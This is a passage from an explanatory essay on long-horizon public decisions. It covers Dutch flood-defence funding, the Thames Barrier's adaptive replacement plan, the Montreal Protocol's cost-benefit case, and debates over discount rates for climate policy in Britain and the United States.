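The study suggests that voters may have been responding, at least in part, to money they received personally, rather than simply being short-sighted. They rewarded relief only when the government paid it directly to individuals. Shared forms of relief, such as clearing debris, earned no more votes than preparedness did. This explanation is also discouraging for a politician who wants to build a dike, because a dike protects everyone behind it without paying anyone directly.

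### A fund and a commissioner

The Dutch have made flood protection less dependent on how much the government of the day supports it. The Delta Act, in force since 2012, set up a long-term programme, a dedicated fund and an independent-minded adviser, the Delta Commissioner, who proposes a new Delta Programme every year. The cabinet must say how it has taken the commissioner's advice into account, according to a ministry note published on the government's gazette site, Officiële Bekendmakingen. On budget day, the cabinet sends the programme to both houses of parliament along with the Delta Fund's budget. A minister can still refuse to pay for a dike, but must do so publicly and respond to the commissioner's case for it.

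The programme also goes through a wider review every six years. According to the Deltaprogramma, the latest review, in September 2026, concluded that continuing on the present course was not an option.

Support for the fund is broad. In March 2026, parties from the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA to the far-right PVV voted for its yearly budget, according to the lower house's record of the vote (Tweede Kamer, *Stemming Begroting Deltafonds 2026*, 2026). Dutch institutions may not fully explain this support, since American voters might also support a flood fund if most of them lived behind dikes. When Eijgenraam wrote in 2009, about 11 million people, two-thirds of the Dutch population, lived in areas vulnerable to serious flooding. Even so, the country acted decisively only after the disaster of 1953.

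A dedicated fund also doesn't guarantee enough money. Most of the Delta Fund's income comes from the infrastructure ministry's budget, and parliament has to approve the fund's spending every year. By spring 2026 the government had withheld compensation for inflation and pushed some of the fund's money into later years. These decisions and cost overruns left too little cash for the planned work, so officials brought forward about €225 million from 2027, according to a budget document from Rijksfinanciën.

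The long-term funding gap is much larger. *Choosing, sharing and adapting*, the summary of the Delta Programme's 2026 edition, put the cost of the programme's measures from 2015 to 2050 at about €38 billion and the budget at €29 billion. *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro*, a regional news report by Omroep Archipel, gives more recent figures of €40 billion needed by 2050 and €28 billion available. About 1,400 kilometres of dikes still need strengthening by 2050.

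In September 2026 the commissioner, Co Verdaas, said the country must at least double what it spends on flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation. DutchNews (2026) reported that this spending is now just over €11 billion a year, about 1% of GDP. The Delta Fund covers only part of it.

Maintenance has also slipped. Two of the six storm surge barriers failed to meet their legal requirements in 2025, according to *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen*, a report by the Dutch current affairs programme EenVandaag. The national water agency rated the barriers' condition "moderate" for the first time, partly because of ageing software. In October the cabinet announced an extra €18 billion for upkeep, but this has to cover roads, bridges and railways as well as waterworks.

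## The Thames Estuary 2100 plan: postponing decisions until set conditions are met

The storm that broke the Dutch dikes in 1953 also flooded eastern England, and it persuaded Britain to build the Thames Barrier, a line of movable steel gates across the river at Woolwich in east London. Since 1982, operators have closed the gates when forecasters expect a tide high enough to spill over the river walls upstream. Rising seas will eventually make the barrier inadequate, and London will have to upgrade or replace it. The date depends on how fast the sea rises, which nobody knows.

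Replacing the Thames Barrier too early or too late would be expensive. The estuary's defences protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a ten-year review by the Environment Agency, the public body that runs the barrier. The Greenwich Wire (2026) reported that a replacement would cost at least £20 billion. At 3% interest, a government that can safely put off spending £20 billion for ten years saves about £5 billion in today's money. It may also avoid building a barrier of the wrong size in the wrong place.

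### Several pathways

In 2012 the agency published a plan that runs to the end of the century but leaves the largest decision for later. It sets out several possible sequences of works, known as adaptive pathways, and the conditions for switching between them.

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the barrier. Four of them compare about equally on costs and benefits: upgrading the existing barrier, using marshes to store flood water and upgrading the barrier later, building a new barrier downstream at Long Reach, and building one at Gravesend Reach, also downstream. More elaborate designs add a second set of gates, plus locks so that ships can pass while the barrier is shut. Current projections don't justify their cost, but the agency expects London to need one of these designs by 2120 whatever it chooses first. None of the cheaper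 options rules this out, since engineers could add gates and locks to the existing barrier or to a new one at either site.

Postponing the choice means that the agency needs rights to land for every option until it picks one, and land in the estuary is in heavy demand. It has marked out search areas of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, and it wants the land secured by 2050.

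Meanwhile the agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls and the number of times the barrier closes. It reviews the evidence every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. If the sea rises faster than expected, the walls must be raised sooner, but to the same heights.

### Counting back from a threshold

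The plan's decision dates come from working backwards. For the barrier, the calculation goes like this.

1. Choose the condition at which the defence is no longer adequate. The barrier has to protect central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year.
2. Estimate when it will fall below that standard. The agency uses the highest scenario in the UK's 2018 climate projections, in which the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rises 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. This gives a date of about 2070.
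3. Subtract the lead time. The agency allows 30 years for planning, approval, design and construction, so it has to choose an option by 2040.

The 2012 plan scheduled the choice for 2050. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the agency brought it forward by ten years to leave enough time for planning and approval. The 2070 date did not change. Underestimating the lead time by ten years therefore moved the decision as much as a ten-year error in predicting sea level rise would have.

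The other deadlines follow the same logic.

| Deadline | Works | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Walls downstream of the barrier 30–60 cm higher | Present walls stop meeting the standard for storm tides |
| 2050 | Some upstream walls about 50 cm higher | The barrier would otherwise close too often |
| 2070 | New or upgraded barrier; downstream walls another 100–150 cm higher | Present barrier and walls fall below the standard |
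| 2090 | Some upstream walls another 50 cm higher | High tides have risen further |
| 2120 | Barrier with a second set of gates and locks | Even higher walls would change the riverside too much |

The Environment Agency wants to close the Thames Barrier no more than 50 times a year on average, because more closures would leave less time for maintenance and disrupt shipping. Higher walls upstream would let operators keep the barrier open during more high tides. In the 2023 update, the agency moved the deadline for raising these walls from 2065 to 2050.

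The 2012 plan also tested an extreme scenario, in which peak storm tides rise by 2.7 metres by 2100, to check that London would still have a workable sequence of defences. But a workable defence could still be built too late. If the sea-level rise projected for 2027 to 2070 happened in half the time, the barrier would fall below its standard in about 2048. With a 30-year lead time, the decision would have been due in 2018.

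In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire, citing the Financial Times, reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Operators are using the gates more often than anticipated, which is wearing them out. A new barrier could take as long as 30 years to build. If it did, the decision would have to be made between 2020 and 2030, and a design chosen in 2026 would open in 2056. In 2021 the agency had judged that the new sea-level projections were unlikely to affect the 2070 date. It may well have been right about the sea, but the 2070 date also depends on the existing barrier lasting until then.

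Planners can use the same procedure for other slow changes. In 2013 the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a general version called Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. For each possible measure, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting its objective, then use scenarios to estimate how soon or how late those conditions could arrive. They draw the measures as lines on a diagram resembling a metro map, with transfer stations where one measure stops working and another can replace it. The map helps planners spot a cheap first step that would leave them with no workable measure to switch to later.

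### What it is worth to wait

In economics, option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In a simplified example with invented figures and no interest, a city can build a flood barrier for £10 billion either now or in twenty years. The sea is equally likely to be rising slowly or fast, and the city will know which by the later date. Without a barrier, a fast rise would cause £30 billion of flood damage after year 20, while a slow rise would cause none.

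| Choice | Cost if the sea rises slowly (£ billion) | Cost if it rises fast (£ billion) | Expected cost (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, and build only if the rise is fast | 0 | 10 | 5 |

A simple cost-benefit test would compare building now with never building, and show that building now saves £5 billion. Waiting saves another £5 billion, because there is a 50% chance that the city never has to build. This second £5 billion is the option value, the most the city should be willing to pay to keep the option of building later, for example by reserving land.

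### Irreversible spending and irreversible damage

Waiting is valuable here only because the city can't get its money back after building a barrier. If it could sell an unneeded barrier for what it paid, building now would have the same expected cost as waiting. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the theory for irreversible decisions, such as developing wild land. Someone who expects to learn more later should demand a higher return before taking an irreversible step.

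The same reasoning can favour acting early. Suppose that a fast-rising sea would also cause a flood during the twenty-year wait. If the city could repair the damage for £2 billion, the expected cost of waiting would rise from £5 billion to £6 billion, and the city should still wait. But if the flood would destroy irreplaceable things worth £16 billion, the expected cost of waiting would be £13 billion, and the city should build now. Building now has the lower expected cost whenever the flood would cause a loss of more than £10 billion.

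The economist Robert Pindyck later analysed both effects together in environmental policy. A government has reason to delay spending money it cannot recover, but delay may allow damage it cannot repair. No general rule determines which effect is stronger, so policymakers have to estimate both.

Under the Thames plan, the agency maintains the existing defences and prepares to raise the walls, since a flood could kill people. It postpones only the choice of a very expensive structure, and only for as long as the present barrier is expected to remain adequate.

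### Noisy data

The number of barrier closures varies widely from year to year. Operators have closed the barrier five times or fewer for flood defence in most years, but they closed it 50 times in 2013–14. Carbon Brief reported that some people, including London's mayor Boris Johnson, then wondered whether the city's flood plans were adequate. That one wet winter did not set off the trigger, because the limit of 50 closures a year applies to an average over time.

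A single winter can also distort the average number of closures. The barrier closed nearly 200 times in its first 38 years, or about four times a year if the winter of 2013–14 is left out. Any ten-year average that includes that winter is roughly double that. As of 2021, the Environment Agency had found no statistically significant increase in closures, yet The Greenwich Wire reports that they may reach 50 a year by 2035. Planning higher walls downstream of the barrier takes 10 to 15 years. If the upstream walls take about as long, planners who wait for a clear trend in closures will probably start too late.

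Unreliable signals also make waiting less valuable. In the two-period example, suppose the city's monitoring is wrong one time in five, both when the sea is rising slowly and when it is rising fast. The city will sometimes build an unnecessary barrier or fail to build a necessary one, so the expected cost of waiting rises to £8 billion and the option value falls from £5 billion to £2 billion.

The agency answers that it sets the dates from projections of high tides instead of waiting for the closure count. The trend in sea level is easier to see than the trend in closures. At Southend the sea rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 between 1990 and 2018. Using the highest scenario also provides some margin for error.

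This is a good answer, but it makes the plan depend heavily on the projections. To rise 1.15 metres by 2100, the sea would have to rise about 13 millimetres a year on average after 2018, more than three times the recent rate. The agency says the measured rise has so far been comparable to the highest scenario, but warns that this may not last because changes in global emissions or the Antarctic ice sheet could significantly alter the rate.

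### Reviews as a way to defer

Regular reviews can also give officials a respectable reason to keep postponing a decision. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticises the agency's "wait-and-see attitude" and notes that Britain took 31 years to get a barrier after the 1953 flood. Most of that time went on deciding what to build and preparing to build it. The government did not settle on the Woolwich site until the late 1960s, and construction began in 1974 and took about ten years.

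The agency replies that it used a high scenario for sea-level rise and that a final decision by 2040 leaves enough time to have a barrier working by 2070. In the same article Ivan Haigh, who studies storm surge barriers, is fairly confident that the present barrier can last until 2050 or 2060. His estimate assumes that London raises its walls, forecasts improve and operators stop using the barrier against river floods. Even by that estimate, a decision in 2040 followed by 30 years of work would be at least ten years late.

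A better defence of the reviews is that the 2023 update brought several deadlines forward and pushed none back. But it also reopened the choice of barrier. The 2012 plan had favoured two options, but a new economic study found that the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer together, so the agency kept all of them under consideration. That may be the right response to new evidence, but it leaves more to settle before 2040.

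Moving a deadline doesn't ensure that the work gets done, as Congress found with its asteroid survey. Private landowners and other organisations maintain 88% of the estuary's fixed defences. In London, if an owner fails to maintain a wall, an 1879 law lets the agency do the work and recover the cost. Even so, Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that some people inside the agency doubt that raising the upstream walls is feasible with so many landowners involved. The government also hasn't decided how to pay for a new barrier.

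### Warning time and lead time

A plan like this needs a measurable precursor that gives warning longer than the lead time. Sea level is a good precursor, with more than a century of records at Southend, but the warning may be too short. With a lead time of 30 years, planners in the 2020s have to recognise what London will need in the 2050s. They can do little to get earlier warning, but they can shorten the lead time by securing the land, completing the design and obtaining planning approval in advance. The agency would then need about ten years' warning instead of 30, if construction took ten years as it did for the first barrier.

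## The ozone layer: limiting chemicals before damage was measured

The Thames plan relies on more than a century of sea-level records, but governments first restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because of a chemical theory, before anyone had measured any damage. Manufacturers had used these gases in refrigerators and aerosol sprays since the 1930s. According to the theory, CFCs would thin the ozone layer, which lies in the upper atmosphere and absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Most CFCs stay in the air for decades or longer, so by the time anyone could detect the damage, much more would be unavoidable.

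### From hypothesis to treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs are too stable to break down near the ground. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and passes it to a loose oxygen atom. It can then react again, so one chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

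The United States banned CFCs from most aerosol sprays in 1978. Nobody had yet detected any ozone loss, so the evidence consisted of the theory, laboratory measurements and computer models. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) describes how one such model's predictions changed as scientists revised the chemistry between 1975 and 1985. With emissions of the two main CFCs held at 1974 levels, the predicted loss averaged 12.4% and never differed from that average by more than about eight percentage points.

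In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, in which they promised research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Ground stations had found no statistically significant change in total ozone between 1970 and 1983.

Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station was thinning sharply every spring. Satellites confirmed the thinning across Antarctica. The lowest reading of the year fell from 194 Dobson units in 1979 to 124 in 1985, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*. (A hundred units equals a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.) No model had predicted the hole, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine, solar activity or air movements had caused it.

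On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which set the first international limits on CFCs. By then scientists had measured severe ozone loss over Antarctica, but they hadn't established its cause. In its risk assessment that year, EPA found too little data to blame chlorine and warned that conditions over Antarctica were too unusual to assume the same would happen elsewhere. Satellite readings suggested a worldwide ozone loss of 4–6%, but nobody had verified them. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later maintained that the treaty was based on the theory that CFCs destroy ozone, not on the Antarctic hole. His account matches EPA's documents, although the hole surely made the theory harder to dismiss.

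Research aircraft were flying into the ozone hole while the diplomats met. Scientists found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine compounds rose, and they announced this about two weeks after the treaty was signed. On 15 March 1988, the day after the US Senate approved the treaty, a panel convened by NASA clearly linked CFCs to the hole and reported larger global ozone losses than expected.

### EPA's estimate of costs and benefits

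The EPA published its full analysis in August 1988 to support the US rules implementing the treaty, though officials had earlier estimates during the negotiations. The EPA assumed that without controls, CFC use would grow until 2050 and then level off, and the ozone layer would lose at least half its ozone by 2100. Among Americans born before 2075, this would cause about 178 million extra cases of the more common skin cancers, 890,000 extra melanomas and 3.7 million extra deaths.

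EPA valued each avoided death at $3 million and used a discount rate of 2% (the next section explains the dispute over such rates). It counted costs up to 2075.

| Policy | Benefits to the US ($ billion, 1985 prices) | Costs to the US ($ billion, 1985 prices) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze CFC use | 3,314 | 7 |
| Freeze, then cut by 20% | 3,396 | 12 |
| Freeze, then cut by 50% | 3,488 | 13 |
| Cut CFCs by 50% and freeze halons, roughly the treaty | 3,575 | 21 |
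| The same measures by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 |

Halons are related chemicals used to put out fires. The treaty's benefits are 170 times its costs. At a discount rate of 6%, the avoided cancer deaths alone would still be worth about 12 times the costs.

A simple freeze accounts for 93% of the treaty's benefits because EPA compared each policy with six decades of unchecked growth. That comparison overstates the treaty's benefits, since governments would almost certainly have acted before half the ozone layer disappeared. The realistic alternative to acting in 1987 was acting later. The benefit of acting ten years sooner must be much smaller than $3.6 trillion, though the emissions from ten more years of growth would have stayed in the atmosphere well into this century.

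The projections also changed a lot. In January 1987, *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #6* (Environmental Research Foundation, 1987) reported an EPA forecast of 40 million skin cancers and 800,000 deaths, less than a quarter of the later figures. If the benefits shrank in proportion to the deaths, they would still be about 37 times the costs.

A later EPA estimate put the benefits at $8 trillion to $32 trillion. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects in *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk* that nobody has measured the predicted long-term rise in ultraviolet light. This is weak evidence against the treaty, since its purpose was to prevent that rise. But the estimated benefits depend on a model of what would have happened without the treaty, so no measurement can confirm them directly.

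Most of the people EPA counted had not yet been born in 1988. About 245 million people lived in the United States that year, and at roughly 4 million births a year, another 350 million would be born by 2075, nearly 60% of the total. They would also live through the years with the thinnest ozone, so their share of the avoided deaths was probably well above 60%. But the costs began immediately. EPA left people born after 2075 out of the main comparison, but found that the benefits to them would also exceed the costs of continuing the controls.

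### Modest cuts that governments could tighten

The 1987 treaty was too weak to solve the problem. It froze CFC use at 1986 levels from 1989, then required a 20% cut by 1993 and a 50% cut by 1998. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply. EPA's risk assessment found that global emissions would have to fall by about 85% just to stop the concentration of either main CFC from rising, because the atmosphere was removing only about 15 tonnes for every 100 emitted. After a 50% cut, emissions would still be more than three times the amount the atmosphere removed.

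But the negotiators had made the limits easy to change. Expert panels must assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. The member governments can then tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers, by a decision called an adjustment. They try to reach consensus first. Under the original rules, if they failed, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided it represented at least half of the members' total consumption. An adjustment binds every member without ratification, normally six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which applies only to countries that ratify it.

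Governments used these powers in 1990, when they agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000. The following year, the EPA's administrator announced that ozone over the United States had thinned by 4–5% in 12 years, more than the 1–3% that earlier studies had indicated (Los Angeles Times, *Ozone Loss Figures Sharply Raised; 200,000 More Deaths Likely*). In 1992 governments brought the deadline forward to 1996.

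Regular reviews can become a way to put off decisions, as critics of the Thames plan complain. That risk was smaller under the ozone treaty because the first cuts were already binding, so the 50% cut would have stayed in force even if a review had ended in deadlock. If a review of the Thames plan stalls, London is left without a new barrier.

### Recovery

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly. The international assessment of 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if current policies continue, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The Antarctic date is 79 years after the treaty. The full 2026 assessment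 is due at the end of the year, according to the US ocean and atmosphere agency (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026) attributed its size to unusual winds and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

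One of the treaty's exemptions may delay the ozone layer's recovery. Companies can still use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that emissions from this use are now slowing recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and space debris could together delay it by up to a decade.

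### The precautionary principle

The preamble to the Montreal Protocol refers to "precautionary measures". Five years later, governments stated the idea in general terms at a UN summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. This is the best-known version of the precautionary principle.

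The main objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that precautions carry risks too, so a rule against taking risks gives no guidance because it forbids both acting and doing nothing. Giving up CFCs and halons was risky because CFCs kept food and medicines cold and halons put out fires in aircraft. EPA listed unknown hazards from replacement chemicals among the costs it couldn't quantify. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many uses, turned out to pose one such hazard. They spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and in 2016 governments had to amend the treaty to limit them.

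Sunstein's objection is strongest against versions of the principle that would ban an activity until someone proves it safe. The Rio wording only rules out one excuse for delay, and it requires measures to be cost-effective. Sunstein accepts weak versions like this, but officials applying them still have to decide how much evidence is enough and how much to spend.

He proposed a narrower rule for catastrophic harm. When officials can estimate the probabilities, they should weigh the expected losses, perhaps paying extra to insure against the worst. When they can't, and one possible outcome is catastrophic, they should choose the option whose worst case is least bad. They also have to check that the precaution isn't ruinously expensive and doesn't create a catastrophic risk of its own.

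In 1987 this rule would have favoured the treaty, because the United States stood to waste perhaps $21 billion if the theory was wrong, while the world could have lost half its ozone if the theory was right and nobody acted. The rule is less helpful when both options could end in catastrophe, and somebody still has to decide which disasters are plausible enough to consider.

Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning was enough to justify the ozone decision, though, without proof or a special principle. Suppose the treaty would bring the benefits EPA estimated if the theory was right, and none if it was wrong. It would then be worth its cost to Americans if the theory had more than a 0.6% chance of being right (21 divided by 3,575). After 13 years of research that had broadly supported the theory, few atmospheric chemists would have put its chances anywhere near that low.

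### Why governments could agree

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. Governments could therefore limit production at relatively few factories instead of checking every refrigerator. DuPont began supporting international limits in 1986.

The producers also stood to gain. EPA planned to divide a shrinking production quota among existing manufacturers, and expected the resulting higher prices to transfer between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion from consumers to manufacturers by 2000. Such profits could tempt companies to delay substitutes, so EPA considered adding a fee. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990.

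Substitutes for CFCs already existed for some uses and were expected soon for others. Users could also reduce their CFC use without a new chemical, for instance by recovering coolant when servicing car air conditioners. The EPA calculated that rapid changes in five key industries would reduce the cost to society up to the year 2000 from $2.9 billion to $1.1 billion, even if every other industry was slow to adapt.

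The United States also had little reason to wait for others to pay for the solution, as countries that share an environmental problem are often tempted to do. EPA estimated that the country would gain 65 times its costs by cutting CFCs even if no other country did. If other countries joined in, Americans would gain another $2.2 trillion at no extra cost, which gave their government a strong reason to press for a treaty. The treaty put pressure on countries that stayed out, because its members agreed to stop buying CFCs from them.

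## Climate change: valuing harm to people decades from now

The ozone treaty was worth its cost at almost any reasonable discount rate, but the case for climate policy depends much more on the rate. Nearly every part of the economy emits carbon dioxide, so cutting emissions costs far more than replacing a few industrial chemicals. A tonne emitted today will keep warming the planet for centuries, so much of the benefit of avoiding it goes to people who are not yet born. How much a government should spend on their behalf depends heavily on how it weighs their losses against costs today.

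### What a discount rate does

Suppose a government can invest money at 3% a year after inflation. To pay for $103 of damage next year, it needs to put aside $100 now, so economists say the damage has a present value of $100. The rate compounds over longer periods, so harm H that occurs t years from now has a present value of H / (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate (3% in this example).

| $1 trillion of harm in | Present value at 7% | At 3% | At 2% |
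|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | $34 billion | $228 billion | $372 billion |
| 100 years | $1.2 billion | $52 billion | $138 billion |
| 200 years | $1.3 million | $2.7 billion | $19 billion |

At a 7% discount rate, it makes sense to pay at most $34 billion now to prevent $1 trillion of harm in 50 years. At 2%, it makes sense to pay up to 11 times as much. For harm 200 years away, the lower rate justifies spending over 14,000 times as much as the higher one. The table assumes that the harm will certainly happen, so the reduction doesn't reflect any doubt about that.

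### The Ramsey formula

Most governments that set a rate from ethical and economic principles start with a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the underlying theory in 1928:

r = δ + μg

- δ is the rate of pure time preference, which is how much less a person's wellbeing counts each year merely because it comes later.
- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person.
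- μ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If μ is 1, an extra pound is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. If μ is 2, it is worth four times as much.

Someone who cares equally about every generation would set δ at zero but could still discount because of the second term. With growth of 2% a year, people will be 2.7 times as rich in 50 years, so losing a pound will hurt them less than it hurts people now. This argument depends on growth continuing. If a disaster leaves later generations poorer, g is negative, and a pound saved for them may be worth more than a pound today.

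### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that called for deep and early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist whose own model supported a slower start, replied in 2007 that Stern's conclusion depended on an unusually low discount rate.

| | δ | μ | g | Discount rate | Present value of $1 trillion of harm in 100 years |
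|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

Stern saw no ethical reason to care less about people because they are born later. He set the pure time discount rate, δ, at 0.1% a year rather than zero only because something other than climate change might wipe out humanity first. A 0.1% annual risk of extinction adds up to nearly 10% over a century.

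Nordhaus thought the discount rate should be consistent with the returns people actually earn and the amounts they save. If other investments return 5.5%, a government that puts money into climate projects returning 1.4% leaves future generations poorer than they could have been. He also showed that, by Stern's method, it would be worth giving up 56% of a year's world consumption today to prevent a problem that would reduce world consumption by 0.1% every year, starting in 2200 and continuing forever.

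In practice, the argument from market returns depends on somebody making the other investment and passing on the proceeds. At 5.5%, $4.7 billion would grow to $1 trillion in a century, but no government keeps a fund like that for the victims of climate change. The 5.5% is also a return on risky investments, and safe ones pay much less.

Nordhaus then ran his model with both sets of values. Stern's values raised the best carbon price for 2015 from $35 to $360 per tonne of carbon. But when Nordhaus kept Stern's δ of 0.1% and raised μ to 3, the price fell back to $36. Equal concern for all generations is therefore not enough to justify drastic emissions cuts. Someone who strongly dislikes inequality, and expects future people to be much richer, has a reason to ask less of the present generation.

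Specialists have since come closer to agreeing. In 2018 Moritz Drupp and colleagues published a survey of about 200 economists. The median discount rate the economists recommended was 2%, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable.

### Why the rate might fall over time

Nobody knows what growth or interest rates will be a century from now. In 1998 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that this uncertainty is itself a reason to discount the more distant future at a lower rate.

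Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% forever. Weitzman averaged the present values calculated at each rate, rather than using the average rate of 3%, because a government compares present values with its costs.

| $1 trillion of harm in | Present value at 1% ($ billion) | At 5% ($ billion) | Average ($ billion) | Single rate that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
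| 50 years | 608 | 87 | 348 | 2.1% |
| 100 years | 370 | 7.6 | 189 | 1.7% |
| 200 years | 137 | 0.06 | 68 | 1.4% |

After 200 years the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the average, which depends almost entirely on the 1% case. The rate keeps falling towards the lowest possible rate.

The French economist Christian Gollier found that if the government instead averages what a dollar invested today will grow to, the high-rate case dominates and the rate seems to rise over time. In 2010 he and Weitzman showed that both methods give a falling rate once the calculation accounts for how much wealth people will have in each case.

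Uncertainty about growth lowers the discount rate substantially only if it is long-lasting, though. Good and bad years that cancel out have little effect. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, tested this with British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations were too small and short-lived to lower the rate much. The rate fell substantially only when they allowed for growth settling into a different long-run pattern. On that basis, they recommended lowering the safe rate by 0.75 percentage points over a century, a smaller drop than in the British guidance at the time.

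### Britain lowers its rate

Britain has used declining discount rates since 2003 in the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging public projects. Until this year, according to the Treasury, the rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Since 2018, the Treasury has limited these calculations to 125 years.

The 3.5% came from the Ramsey formula. The Treasury set δ at 0.5%, μ at 1 and g at 2%, then added 1% for catastrophic risk. But the growth figure was an average for 1949 to 1999, and growth has since slowed. Freeman and Groom, whom the Treasury commissioned to review the rate, recommended a new calculation:

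1. Reduce g to 1.5% and raise μ to 1.25, which gives 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% = 2.375%.
2. Subtract 0.5% because a severe economic disaster is possible, which makes it more valuable to save for the future. This gives 1.875%.
3. Round up to 2%, which is close to the return on inflation-protected government bonds and to the rates that experts recommend.
4. Add 1% because most public projects bring their largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them least. The total is 3%.

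Protection against disasters has the opposite pattern. A pandemic programme brings little benefit in most years but an enormous one in a terrible year. Freeman and Groom therefore recommended subtracting 0.5 percentage points in the last step instead of adding 1, which gives a rate of 1.5%. They would allow this only in exceptional cases and with the Treasury's consent.

| £1 trillion of benefits in | Old rates (£ billion) | Recommended standard rates (£ billion) | Recommended rates for disaster protection (£ billion) |
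|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 197 | 251 | 524 |
| 100 years | 51 | 78 | 339 |

For a benefit a century away, the type of project matters far more than the new growth figures. Departments will have a strong incentive to describe ordinary projects as disaster protection, which is a good reason to require the Treasury's consent.

In November 2026 the government cut the headline rate to 3% and promised to review it every five years, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

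Freeman and Groom recommended against using a standard discount rate beyond 125 years. Over such periods, a small error in the rate compounds into a large error in the result, so they wanted officials to examine directly how a project would affect people's welfare.

### The United States changes its rate twice

American agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office. The 2003 version has two discount rates. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, the 3% rate represents how people weigh present against future consumption, and the 7% rate is the average pre-tax return on private capital. A rule that costs $100 billion now and prevents $1 trillion of harm in 50 years easily passes a cost-benefit test at 3% and badly fails it at 7%, so officials can emphasise whichever result they prefer.

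In November 2023 the Biden administration issued a new version of Circular A-4 with a default discount rate of 2%, Xie reports in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The budget office had mostly repeated the 2003 calculation with newer data. One common measure of the safe return on savings had been below 3% in every quarter since 2003, according to a document published by the American Economic Association. But one of the nine outside reviewers recalls in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that most of them thought the changes to the discount rate were ill-advised.

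The new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023). That January, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025).

The discount rate has an even larger effect on the social cost of carbon, the present value of all the future harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Federal agencies began using such estimates in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). In 2023 EPA put the cost at $190 a tonne with a discount rate of 2%, compared with $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. The first Trump administration had put it at roughly $1 to $7, partly because it used rates of 3% and 7% and partly because it counted only harm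 within the United States.

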